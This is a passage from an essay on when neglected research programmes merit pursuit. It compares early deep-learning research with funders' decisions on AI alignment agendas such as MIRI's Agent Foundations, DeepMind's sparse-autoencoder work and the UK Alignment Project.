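The networks of the time ran on ordinary computers, and few people attended events such as CIFAR's 2005 summer school. A sceptic could answer that the main risk was to careers. A student who spent five years on neural networks gave up five years on methods that the leading conferences preferred. Hinton, who had a permanent post, did not run that risk. So the premise that the work required little sacrifice is more convincing for a funder or an established professor than for a student.

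Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, wanted methods that could learn to see, hear and understand language with little human help. They complained that most people who applied machine learning to a new task designed its features by hand, which they called "defeatism", and that others were in "denial", assuming that a general-purpose method such as the support vector machine could already learn anything. A method that learned its own features would save a great deal of labour. Recognising objects in photographs without hand-designed features would alone have been valuable enough to justify research that cost so little. Supporters therefore had an answer for any sceptic who objected that AI researchers had made promises like Bengio and LeCun's since the 1950s, and that a big enough promise can justify almost any project.

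Supporters could cite the success of the cheque readers and, by 2007, of commercial systems that read handwriting on tablet computers and detected faces in video. All of these used convolutional networks, whose designers had built in some knowledge about images. A sceptic could fairly say that they were weak evidence that other deep networks would work, or that any network could recognise thousands of kinds of object. That is a reason to put the chance of success lower, but not at zero.

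In 2005 it was not clear what to try next, because researchers had no general remedy for the difficulty of training deep networks. Pretraining changed this in 2006. In a talk the following July, LeCun (2007) named the training of deep networks as one of two big problems in machine learning. Bengio and LeCun reported that simpler layers, which only learned to reproduce their input, gave results similar to Hinton's, and that pretraining each layer with labels worked less well than pretraining it without them. Researchers now had a procedure they could vary and measure. A sceptic could still object that one procedure, tested mostly on simple problems, was not much to base a programme on.

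### The limits of comparing inputs with stored examples

Bengio and LeCun's main target was the kernel machine, a family of methods that includes the support vector machine. A kernel machine stores some or all of its training examples and classifies a new input x by comparing it with each of them:

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the stored examples, K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights α and the constant b. The machine puts x in one class if f(x) is positive and in the other if it is negative. In the common Gaussian version, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and σ is a width the researcher chooses. At a distance of σ, an example has 37 per cent of its full influence. At 3σ it has about 0.01 per cent, so the answer depends almost entirely on the nearest examples.

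This works well when the right answer rarely changes between similar inputs. When it changes often, the machine needs stored examples near each change. Along any straight line through the space of inputs, a Gaussian machine with k stored examples can change its answer at most 2k times. If the true boundary between the classes crosses the line 19 times, the machine needs at least 10 examples to reproduce it. A larger σ does not help, because it makes f too smooth to follow the boundary.

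The number of examples a machine needs can grow very quickly when inputs vary in several ways at once. A handwritten letter, for example, can shift, stretch, slant and rotate. Suppose each kind of variation has a range R, and the answer stays roughly the same only over a distance r. With d kinds of variation, the machine has to cover about (R/r)^d separate regions with examples. If R/r is 10, there are 10 regions for one kind of variation, 100 for two and a million for six.

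Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of ones, is an extreme case. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the nearest neighbours of every string belong to the opposite class. A Gaussian machine that stores training strings needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to solve the problem for d digits, or 524,288 for 20 digits. A layered circuit can work out the parity of pairs of digits, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 20 digits, it needs only 19 simple components in five layers.

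The circuit is small because each layer reuses the results of the previous one. Bengio and LeCun hoped that deep networks would do the same with images. A network that has learned to detect a stroke can use the detector for every letter that contains the stroke, including in arrangements that were not in its training data. A kernel machine that compares whole images has to store an example of each arrangement.

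They also had experimental evidence from NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys. LeCun and others had photographed each toy from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting. They trained their systems on 25 of the toys and tested them on the other 25. In the harder version of the test, the toys varied in position and size and had cluttered backgrounds. A Gaussian support vector machine misclassified 43.3 per cent of the test images, and a convolutional network misclassified 7.2 per cent. After one pass through the training images, which took about a twenty-sixth of the computing time the support vector machine needed, the network's error rate was 16.4 per cent. The best system, a support vector machine that classified features the network had learned, had an error rate of 5.9 per cent.

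Sceptics had good answers to much of this, and Bengio and LeCun conceded several of them. Real images may vary in only a few ways that matter, and the machine would then need far fewer examples. An approximate boundary may also be good enough. If most inputs lie far from the boundary with 19 crossings, a machine with two Gaussians could classify nearly all of them correctly. Most of the theorems apply only to Gaussian or similar kernels, and the result for parity assumes that the machine can place its Gaussians only on training strings. If it could place them anywhere, 21 would be enough for strings of 20 digits. Researchers could also design a better measure of similarity for each task, though this would take work.

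The comparison on NORB was also rather one-sided. LeCun had helped create both the network and the test. The network's design took account of how images are laid out, while the support vector machine worked from raw pixels. A fairer comparison would have given the support vector machine good hand-designed features, as most practitioners would have done.

The mathematics also does not show that training will find a small layered solution where one exists, and before 2006 training usually had not. Bengio and LeCun had given good reasons to suspect that kernel machines had a limit, and had measured one for a common version of the method. This made an alternative worth trying, but did not show that deep networks would do better in general. Bengio's (2007) summer-school slides described most commonly used learning algorithms as "severely limited", which was a stronger claim than the theorems supported.

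### How neglected the work was

The premise that few people were working on the problem is true if "the problem" means how to train deep networks. According to Bengio and LeCun, the vast majority of research on neural networks concerned those with a single hidden layer, and deep networks rarely appeared in the machine-learning literature. Sceptics could deny that neural networks in general were short of researchers, because in Cardon and colleagues' count, publications on neural networks overtook those on symbolic AI in the mid-1990s.

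Sceptics could also say that few people worked on deep networks because competent people had tried them and given up. As with the bacterial theory of ulcers, this was a reason for doubt, but having so few researchers also meant that an extra one could contribute more.

### What the proposed criteria would have recommended

The earlier criteria for judging promise do not all agree about neural networks in 2007.

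| Criterion | Recommendation in about 2007 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Laudan's rate of progress | Probably kernel methods | The answer depends on the period, the number of workers and which problems count |
| Whitt's historical indices | Some support for networks, which had spread from digits to faces and handwriting | Poor results on larger images |
| Whitt's formal indices | Networks, because researchers had a new training procedure and shared tests | The analogy with the brain was weak, since nobody understood the brain well |
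| Expected value minus cost | Networks, if for example success had a 5 per cent chance and was worth more than 20 times the cost | Nobody could check either figure |
| Community model | A minority on networks, because they might succeed where kernel methods failed | Both might fail for lack of labelled data |

In the decade before 2007, researchers extended kernel machines and related methods well beyond classification, using them to find simple structure in complicated data, group similar items, and learn from a few labelled examples among many unlabelled ones. The best-known gains for neural networks in that period were on handwritten digits. Kernel methods would probably have been ahead in the number of problems solved. Counting only from 2006, or dividing by the number of researchers working on each approach, might have put neural networks ahead.

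Laudan's rule would not have forbidden work on neural networks. But Bengio and LeCun's complaint about hand-designed features suggests a reason to distrust the rate of problem-solving in this case. They granted that such features often gave quick results on a particular task, but each solution left almost as much work to do on the next one. A research tradition can therefore solve problems quickly without getting much closer to solving the one its critics care about most. Laudan could reply that important problems should count for more, though in 2007 researchers disagreed about which problems were important.

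### Programmes that did not succeed

Fischer warns that judging past research by present standards risks anachronism. Using neural networks as the example carries a related danger, because people discuss them because they succeeded and seldom ask how many other minority programmes had an equally good case.

Communications of the ACM describes several approaches that attracted researchers in the 1990s, as the older kind of AI lost support. One was artificial life, the attempt to study living processes by simulating them. In the ecologist Tom Ray's system Tierra, programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time. Ray claimed that they evolved in the same patterns as living populations, but much faster. The philosopher Andy Clark's AI textbook listed artificial life, broadly defined, as one of the three main approaches, along with symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial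 life later died out as a unifying discipline, although biologists still simulate living processes.

Other programmes had mixed results. Rodney Brooks argued that robots should become intelligent by interacting with their surroundings, as insects do, instead of by planning from an internal model. A company he founded with his students sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but his approach did not come to dominate AI as deep networks later did. Many people also expected software agents to roam computer networks looking for information and bargains for their owners.

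Someone in the mid-1990s could have defended artificial life with much the same six premises. Simulations needed few resources, success would have been remarkable, Tierra was an early result, there were obvious experiments to try next, older methods seemed to have stalled, and the field was small. If ten such programmes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The founders of a successful programme would then look farsighted, even if nothing had distinguished their programme from the other nine.

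An argument for pursuing a programme does not imply that the programme will succeed, so it can support programmes that fail. The success of neural networks is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is a good guide. A proper test would require finding all the programmes that satisfied the six premises and seeing how many were worth the resources spent on them. People could see one advantage of neural networks at the time, which was that banks were already using them.

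### Good work for reasons that did not last

Researchers soon found that pretraining was often unnecessary. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote that nobody appeared to have trained deep multi-layer networks successfully before 2006. They investigated why ordinary training did so badly when the connections started from random values.

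A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that, on tasks with large labelled datasets, deep networks of rectifiers could reach their best performance without pretraining. Rectifiers are units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Pretraining could still help when researchers had a lot of extra unlabelled data. Cireşan and colleagues had already set their 2010 record on digit recognition without pretraining.

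So the supporters of 2007 were right that deep networks were worth developing, but partly wrong about what training them required. Their choice was still reasonable, because pretraining had improved results in the experiments available to them, and a reason for pursuit can be good even if later work makes it obsolete. Like Dalton's false assumption about compounds, pretraining gave researchers a way to begin. Once they had deep networks that worked, they could investigate why ordinary training had failed.

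How much credit the supporters deserve as forecasters depends partly on whether they were right about why deep networks would succeed. Someone who predicted in 2007 that deep networks would succeed because of pretraining was right about the outcome but largely wrong about the cause. A sceptic who doubted that pretraining was the answer was at least partly right.

### Waiting for hardware and data

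Hooker (2020) coined the term "the hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples, because ordinary processors were poorly suited to training them, which made the idea look worse than it was for decades.

The supporters of neural networks had little control over the hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind for CUDA. As Understanding AI recounts, the company spent heavily on it, investors were dismayed, and by the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70 per cent. ImageNet also depended on a tool from outside the field, Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Li's team had calculated that labelling the images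 would take more than 18 years, but after she learned of Mechanical Turk, it took two.

The premise that the work was cheap holds for research on the networks themselves, but the success of 2012 also required expensive chips and a huge dataset, which other people had funded for other purposes. An observer in 2005 who doubted that neural networks could recognise thousands of kinds of object on the computers of the day was probably right.

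But some of this was foreseeable. Processors had been getting faster for decades. From the 1970s, IBM's speech researchers had shown that a program trained on a large amount of text could do better than rules written by linguists, and by about 1992 this approach was mainstream in language processing. It was therefore reasonable to expect learning methods to improve with more data and computing.

Bengio and LeCun also gave a reason to expect neural networks to benefit more from larger datasets than kernel machines would. With most algorithms of the time, the computation needed to train a kernel machine grew at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples required at least a hundred times as much computation. They found that training time for convolutional networks grew more slowly than the number of examples. They acknowledged that newer algorithms were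 reducing the problem for kernel machines. Even so, someone who expected much larger datasets had a reason to work on neural networks that did not depend on pretraining or on any theorem about parity.

Hooker's word "lottery" is therefore slightly misleading. The blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), which argues against Hooker's view, attributes most of the differences between deep-learning systems and brains to the hardware each runs on. On that account, which method is best may depend on the machine. If so, suiting the computers that people will soon have is a merit in a research programme, provided that someone can foresee what those computers will be like.

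Hooker asks which of today's failures would look like successes on different hardware. The question is reasonable, but supporters of any stalled programme can ask it, and she admits that it is hard to know what would have happened if suitable hardware had arrived earlier. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that a hardware lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines run well, while holding back ideas that do not suit those machines. The graphics cards that helped neural networks may therefore have made it harder to judge rival methods fairly.

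### Three different claims about the sceptics

People who say the sceptics were wrong about neural networks may mean any of three things, and the evidence from 2005 to 2007 supports them to different degrees.

The first conclusion, that some researchers should have worked on neural networks, was reasonable by 2005 and stronger by 2007. The sceptics' replies give reasons to lower estimates of the likely payoff and the chance of success, but a modest chance of a valuable result was enough to justify the work. Neural networks already did well at recognising digits, very few people were studying how to train deep ones, and there were signs that kernel machines would struggle with more complicated images. This does not mean that any particular student was obliged to take the risk.

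The second claim, that most researchers should have worked on neural networks, has much less support. Kernel methods were still producing useful results, and a field gains less from each additional person on the same programme. Before CUDA, a thousand more people working on neural networks would have faced the same slow processors. Some of them might have turned to graphics cards or large datasets sooner, but nobody can say how much difference that would have made. The success of neural networks after 2012 does not show that most of the field should have moved to them in 2005.

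Contrary to the third claim, the sceptics were on the whole right to accept the rival methods. Someone who needed a reliable classifier in 2005 and had a moderate amount of data had good reason to use a support vector machine, which was about as accurate as a neural network on many problems and more dependable to train. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article goes further, arguing that conventional wisdom was right because the components of AlexNet did not work until someone combined them. That is too strong, since neural networks had been reading cheques since the 1990s, but it is fair for work on large collections of photographs.

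Some sceptics wrongly inferred from the merits of support vector machines that nobody needed to work on anything else. Bengio and LeCun's "denial" is an example, and so is marking down a paper because its title mentions neural networks, if any reviewers did that. By 2006 the NORB results were a good reason to doubt that an ordinary support vector machine would be enough for cluttered images. A researcher could have taken those results seriously, kept using support vector machines in her own work, and voted to fund a colleague who wanted to train deep networks.

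## How funders have decided on unproven alignment agendas

Most AI alignment agendas have produced some early work but no result that outsiders accept as success. Some funders and research teams have published their reasons for backing or dropping such agendas. Their accounts show whether they accepted the ideas they backed or only thought somebody should pursue them.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

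The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Under its main agenda, Agent Foundations, it tried to work out in theory how a powerful AI system could reason reliably. One problem was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Another was how it could trust its own reasoning, or that of a successor it had designed. Soares (2016), writing as MIRI's director in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, said that the aim was not to build AI out of theorem provers. The researchers imagined designing a safe system on a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on the obstacles that would remain even with that much computing power.

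Nobody had shown that solving these problems would make real AI systems safer, or that MIRI was making good progress on them. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), investigated both questions in 2016.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers assessed the written work, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. The review form had separate questions about how good a paper was and how promising the work seemed as safety research.

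Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how sharply the answers could differ. One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that update themselves. Ideally, such a program would prove that its new version was safe before installing it. But Gödel's theorems imply that no sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply prove the safety of a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that allows a chain of such proofs of any chosen length, though longer chains need stronger mathematical assumptions.

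The outside reviewer and two of the advisers all thought well of the result but disagreed about whether to pursue the programme behind it. The reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and recommended more work on it. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than typical safety research because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. The other adviser had similar doubts but found it about as promising as other safety research.

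Soares accepted many of the criticisms but thought the disagreement came mainly from two other questions: how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Reviewing individual papers could not settle either question. He also said the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems were hard to explain, and hoped they would become easier to judge as MIRI built a record of successes and failures.

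Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it could support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

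MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time for discussion. If MIRI was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against the agenda. But any review of that length would then have been nearly useless, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to assess the agenda.

It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave MIRI $500,000. Its main considerations were of several kinds.

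| Consideration | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| The reviewed papers showed limited progress | Against acceptance, and to some extent against pursuit |
| The advisers might be wrong, success could be very valuable, and other funders were unlikely to pay | For pursuit |
| The grant would bring more researchers and more varied approaches into the field | For pursuit, as part of a division of labour |
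| MIRI had begun a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which might go better | For pursuing a different agenda |
| MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI early and in detail | Partly a record of useful work, partly a reason to reward it |
| Senior staff had given a lot of time to the review | Neither; it was compensation |

None of these was a reason to accept that Agent Foundations would work. But the funder worried about how others would interpret its decision. It thought one could argue for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". Outsiders often treat a large grant as an endorsement, so a funder who wants to pay for pursuit without implying acceptance may give less than the work could use. MIRI (2016) reported that the grant was still its largest to date and would help it double its research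 team again.

### Hits-based giving

Five months before the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director had published a general defence of such decisions, *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016). He wrote that the organisation would support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He considered a grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths as good as one that would certainly prevent 500, because their expected value is the same. He suspected that in philanthropy, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes account for most of the results and make up for many failures.

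This is an argument about expected gains, so it gives reasons for pursuit. Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for "hits" should not insist on strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of most experts, because other funders would probably already be supporting an idea that had these. But he thought it would be a bad sign if no experts at all agreed, and that a funder should study the field closely and consider both the best and the worst plausible outcomes.

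Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Like neural networks, these are successes, so they cannot show how often such bets work. Karnofsky thought hits were probably hard to predict.

It would also take a long time to find out whether a funder was choosing well. If ten independent grants each have a 10 per cent chance of success, all ten will fail about a third of the time, so ten failures in a row would be little evidence that the funder's estimates were too high. Thirty failures in a row would be better evidence, since the chance of that is only about 4 per cent, but a small field may not have 30 separate agendas to fund.

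Karnofsky also accepted the risk that the funder would rely on people in its own circle. He thought that excluding friends' advice would mean losing some of the best opportunities, so he proposed disclosing such ties and looking for opposing views. The risk arose in the MIRI review, where one of the four advisers, Paul Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem, since he had studied it longest. It had also asked for work by newer MIRI staff, partly to avoid reviewing papers he might have contributed to.

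### The larger grants to MIRI

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant to MIRI, it expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To continue its support after that, Open Philanthropy would probably need a clearer case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and close to the sum it had previously refused. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner than planned. First, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction". Second, it had by then made more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would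 look like a special endorsement.

Logical induction grew out of two of the papers reviewed in 2016. Soares explains that one gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims consistently with the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive could not add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to assign probabilities that fit observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π, but has not calculated a much later one, should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest methods for achieving these two aims conflicted, and logical induction combined their advantages. Soares conceded that neither paper was compelling on its own, so reviewers who assessed them separately could easily have missed why MIRI valued them.

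The new review was good evidence that MIRI could produce strong mathematics. It was a reason to accept one result, and Open Philanthropy used it to argue for pursuing the agenda. Open Philanthropy said that its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical, but that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable research had become much more robust. This argument combines a modest claim about probability with a large one about value. Better mathematics supports the claim about probability only if it is relevant to real AI systems, which the advisers had doubted most.

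The grant also did not clearly meet the 2016 conditions. Another review of technical quality did not make the case for relevance clearer, and logical induction was not part of the machine-learning agenda. The result might count as "some other new benefit", but that condition is broad enough to cover almost anything. This matters less because the funder had not promised to stop. It had presented the conditions as a guide to its later reassessment and remained free to change its mind.

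Open Philanthropy then gave $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, on a committee's recommendation, and $7,703,750 in April 2020, which brought the total for the four grants to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) describes the pros and cons as similar to those in earlier write-ups and says the committee's combined judgments determined the sum. The largest of the four grants therefore did not depend on a new public argument that the research was succeeding.

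MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) mentions that Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's budget. This was a safeguard because other donors also had to find the work worth supporting.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind made the opposite kind of decision and cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. As a language model processes a sentence, its internal state is a long list of numbers, few of which individually correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rebuild each such list by combining a few patterns from a large set. Researchers call these patterns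 latents, and hoped that each would match one concept, such as "question" or "violence".

Nobody knew whether the latents were the concepts the model used, because there was no list of true concepts to compare them with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already do something that simpler tools could not.

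They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal state. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a classifier using only a few latents might do better on unfamiliar ones. Such a classifier has fewer patterns to draw on, so it should be less likely to learn accidental features of the training examples.

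The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.999. Classifiers that used a single latent did much worse. With about 20 latents, they did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on the new ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

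Another test suggested that one cause was the autoencoder discarding information that mattered for the task. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's state instead of on the state itself, the score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The latents did help the team find faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless examples included questions, which the team noticed because a latent for question marks separated the two groups so well. Correcting such faults also improved the linear probe's training data, so the comparison understated how useful the autoencoders had been.

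Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They now thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability, a hope that had motivated much of the field's investment. They did not call the method useless, and they thought future work on its limits would be valuable. They speculated that the field had put too many people on it, which is compatible with wanting some to continue. They would consider returning if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's main faults.

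### The case for continuing

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was poor. In an exchange about the decision, he argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. He thought the result counted against the usefulness of interpretability in general, in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help. He preferred tests in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use.

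Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform best. A member of the team replied to Marks that the team had also based its decision on other evidence. Several other practical tests had failed, researchers had found many faults in the latents, and the few successes seemed rather contrived.

Both points can be right. Suppose a good method had a 50 per cent chance of passing such a test and a poor one had a 20 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the method equally likely to be good or poor should lower their estimate that it is good to about 38 per cent after one failure, and to about 20 per cent after three independent failures. Failures on a weak test can therefore contribute to a strong case against a method, provided they do not share a cause.

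Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported another failure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods across many classification tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* recounts how promising results kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative, though they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. This evidence is useful but not fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. A group at Anthropic found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues found this approach of little help in their own task, and note that Kantamneni and colleagues did not find it systematically better than a more elaborate kind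 of probe.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) dealt more directly with the lack of known answers by using artificial data made from chosen features, so that the researchers could check which ones an autoencoder found. The February preprint reported that an autoencoder recovered only 9 per cent of them. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, while still accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can thus reproduce its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it. Real models may represent concepts differently from the artificial data, but poor recovery is a more serious problem for the original hope than losing to a linear probe, because the method was meant to find true features.

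Defenders of sparse autoencoders now tend to propose a different use for them. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that they may be poor at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering ones they do not. This fits the question-mark episode, in which nobody had thought to look for the fault.

It also explains results that were already known. Lakatos would have counted this as progress only if it led to new predictions that came true. Researchers could test it by naming a discovery task in advance and comparing sparse autoencoder latents with the best simple alternative. The comparison is necessary because Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well without sparse autoencoders. The narrower aim may well be worth pursuing, but someone who joined the programme to find a model's true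 concepts has less reason to stay.

### The Alignment Project

Public funders have mostly had to choose among many small projects instead of judging one agenda. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The government quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Urgency and neglect are reasons to pursue alignment research as a whole, so they do not help funders choose between proposals.

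For that, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's research priorities;
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
- innovation beyond small improvements to existing work;
- tangible outputs that other people can use;
- a team and budget that are likely to deliver.

None of these five criteria requires reviewers to think that an approach is correct, so all of them are criteria for pursuit. They can conflict, however. Applicants have to show originality and also describe their expected outcomes and a realistic way to reach them, which is easier for work that resembles earlier work. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds to the difficulty by suggesting projects of four to six months, though the institute will consider longer ones. Six months is enough to test a technique or prove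 a theorem, but at that length, researchers on a programme like Agent Foundations would have to apply for funding for one small part at a time.

Applicants first submitted a short outline. Those who passed then had about four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. A panel that did not include the sponsors made the final assessment, and each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. Scoring by individual funders gives an unusual idea more than one chance to find a supporter, and it gives some influence to companies such as Anthropic, which build the systems the research is meant to make safe.

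The first round grew well beyond its original budget. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the 60 grants, which averaged £450,000 and totalled £27 million, went to eight countries, and that OpenAI had added about £5.6 million to the fund. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so at most 7.5 per cent succeeded. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline for outlines and the first decisions. In that week, reviewers could exclude unsuitable proposals, but they could not have examined each one as Dewey examined MIRI's agenda. In March 2026 Cummings expected a second round to open that summer.

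The fund pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work, and only if they report on agreed milestones. This protects public money against projects that do nothing. But such milestones only show whether a project is on schedule. A team can deliver every report on time while its approach turns out to be hopeless, and a careful negative result may be what the funder needs.

### Who judged, and what could end the work

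| | MIRI grants | Sparse autoencoders | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Funder's staff, advisers and outside academics; later a committee | The researchers themselves | A panel and the individual funders |
| Resources | About $14.6 million, 2016–2020 | Staff time and computing | £27 million in the first round |
| Set beforehand | Broad conditions for renewal | A prediction about one task, with no agreed rule for stopping | Milestones for each project |
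| What followed | Larger grants | Lower priority after several negative results | A second round planned for 2026 |

None of these groups said in advance what result would end their support for an approach. The DeepMind team came closest, because it said what it expected a good method to do and chose a task that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the latents. Open Philanthropy had no comparable test for Agent Foundations. A theory of ideal reasoning may have no practical use for many years even if it is sound, so Open Philanthropy had to rely on experts' opinions of the mathematics.

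The DeepMind team cut back its own programme, while Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, increased its support for MIRI despite its doubts. Neither decision fits Rovelli's worry that scientists find it hard to give up a theory they have worked on for years, which would suggest leaving such decisions to outsiders. The DeepMind team probably found cutting back easier because its members could move to other interpretability projects and keep their jobs. MIRI depended on donors for its whole budget, and would have had to replace about half of it if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn after 2017. But because the support was general, MIRI could change its research without asking permission, as it had when it added the machine-learning agenda in 2016.

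## Which reasons for pursuit hold for alignment research

Supporters of neglected alignment agendas can point to neural networks, which succeeded after most machine-learning researchers had set them aside. Experts now doubt many alignment agendas too, so supporters can argue that somebody should fund those agendas.

This argument rests on one dismissed programme that succeeded and leaves out those that failed. Suppose historians can name four dismissed programmes that later succeeded. The success rate is 20 per cent if experts dismissed 20 programmes in all, but only 0.2 per cent if they dismissed 2,000. In the earlier comparison, the long shot was worth choosing if its chance of success was above 4.5 per cent, so whether to choose it depends on how many programmes experts dismissed.

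Neural networks also had an easy-to-run test that both sides accepted, the MNIST digits, and the task was close to work that banks were paying for. Agent Foundations never had such a test, and interpretability researchers disagreed about whether Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders was fair. Alignment researchers most want to know how future systems will behave, but they can experiment only on present ones.

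In 2007, supporters of neural networks could argue for pursuing them because the costs were low, the goal was valuable, the next step was clear and there were too few researchers. This argument is the better part of the comparison with alignment research. An alignment agenda can have the same merits, but its supporters have to show this for each agenda. Experts' dismissal of an agenda suggests only that few people are working on it.

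### Mistakes in the right direction

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi 2022) gives a fuller defence of unproven agendas. Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them, so he recommended pursuing agendas that he did not accept. His title alludes to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a conjecture that the two had formulated.

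One of Shimi's examples is the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He disagreed with how the centre stated the problem and with every proposed solution. He still valued the work because it had pushed other people to solve the problem or explain why they could not. He also wanted researchers to use different approaches, since each approach yields less new evidence the longer people use it. Kitcher gives a similar reason for dividing a community between two methods.

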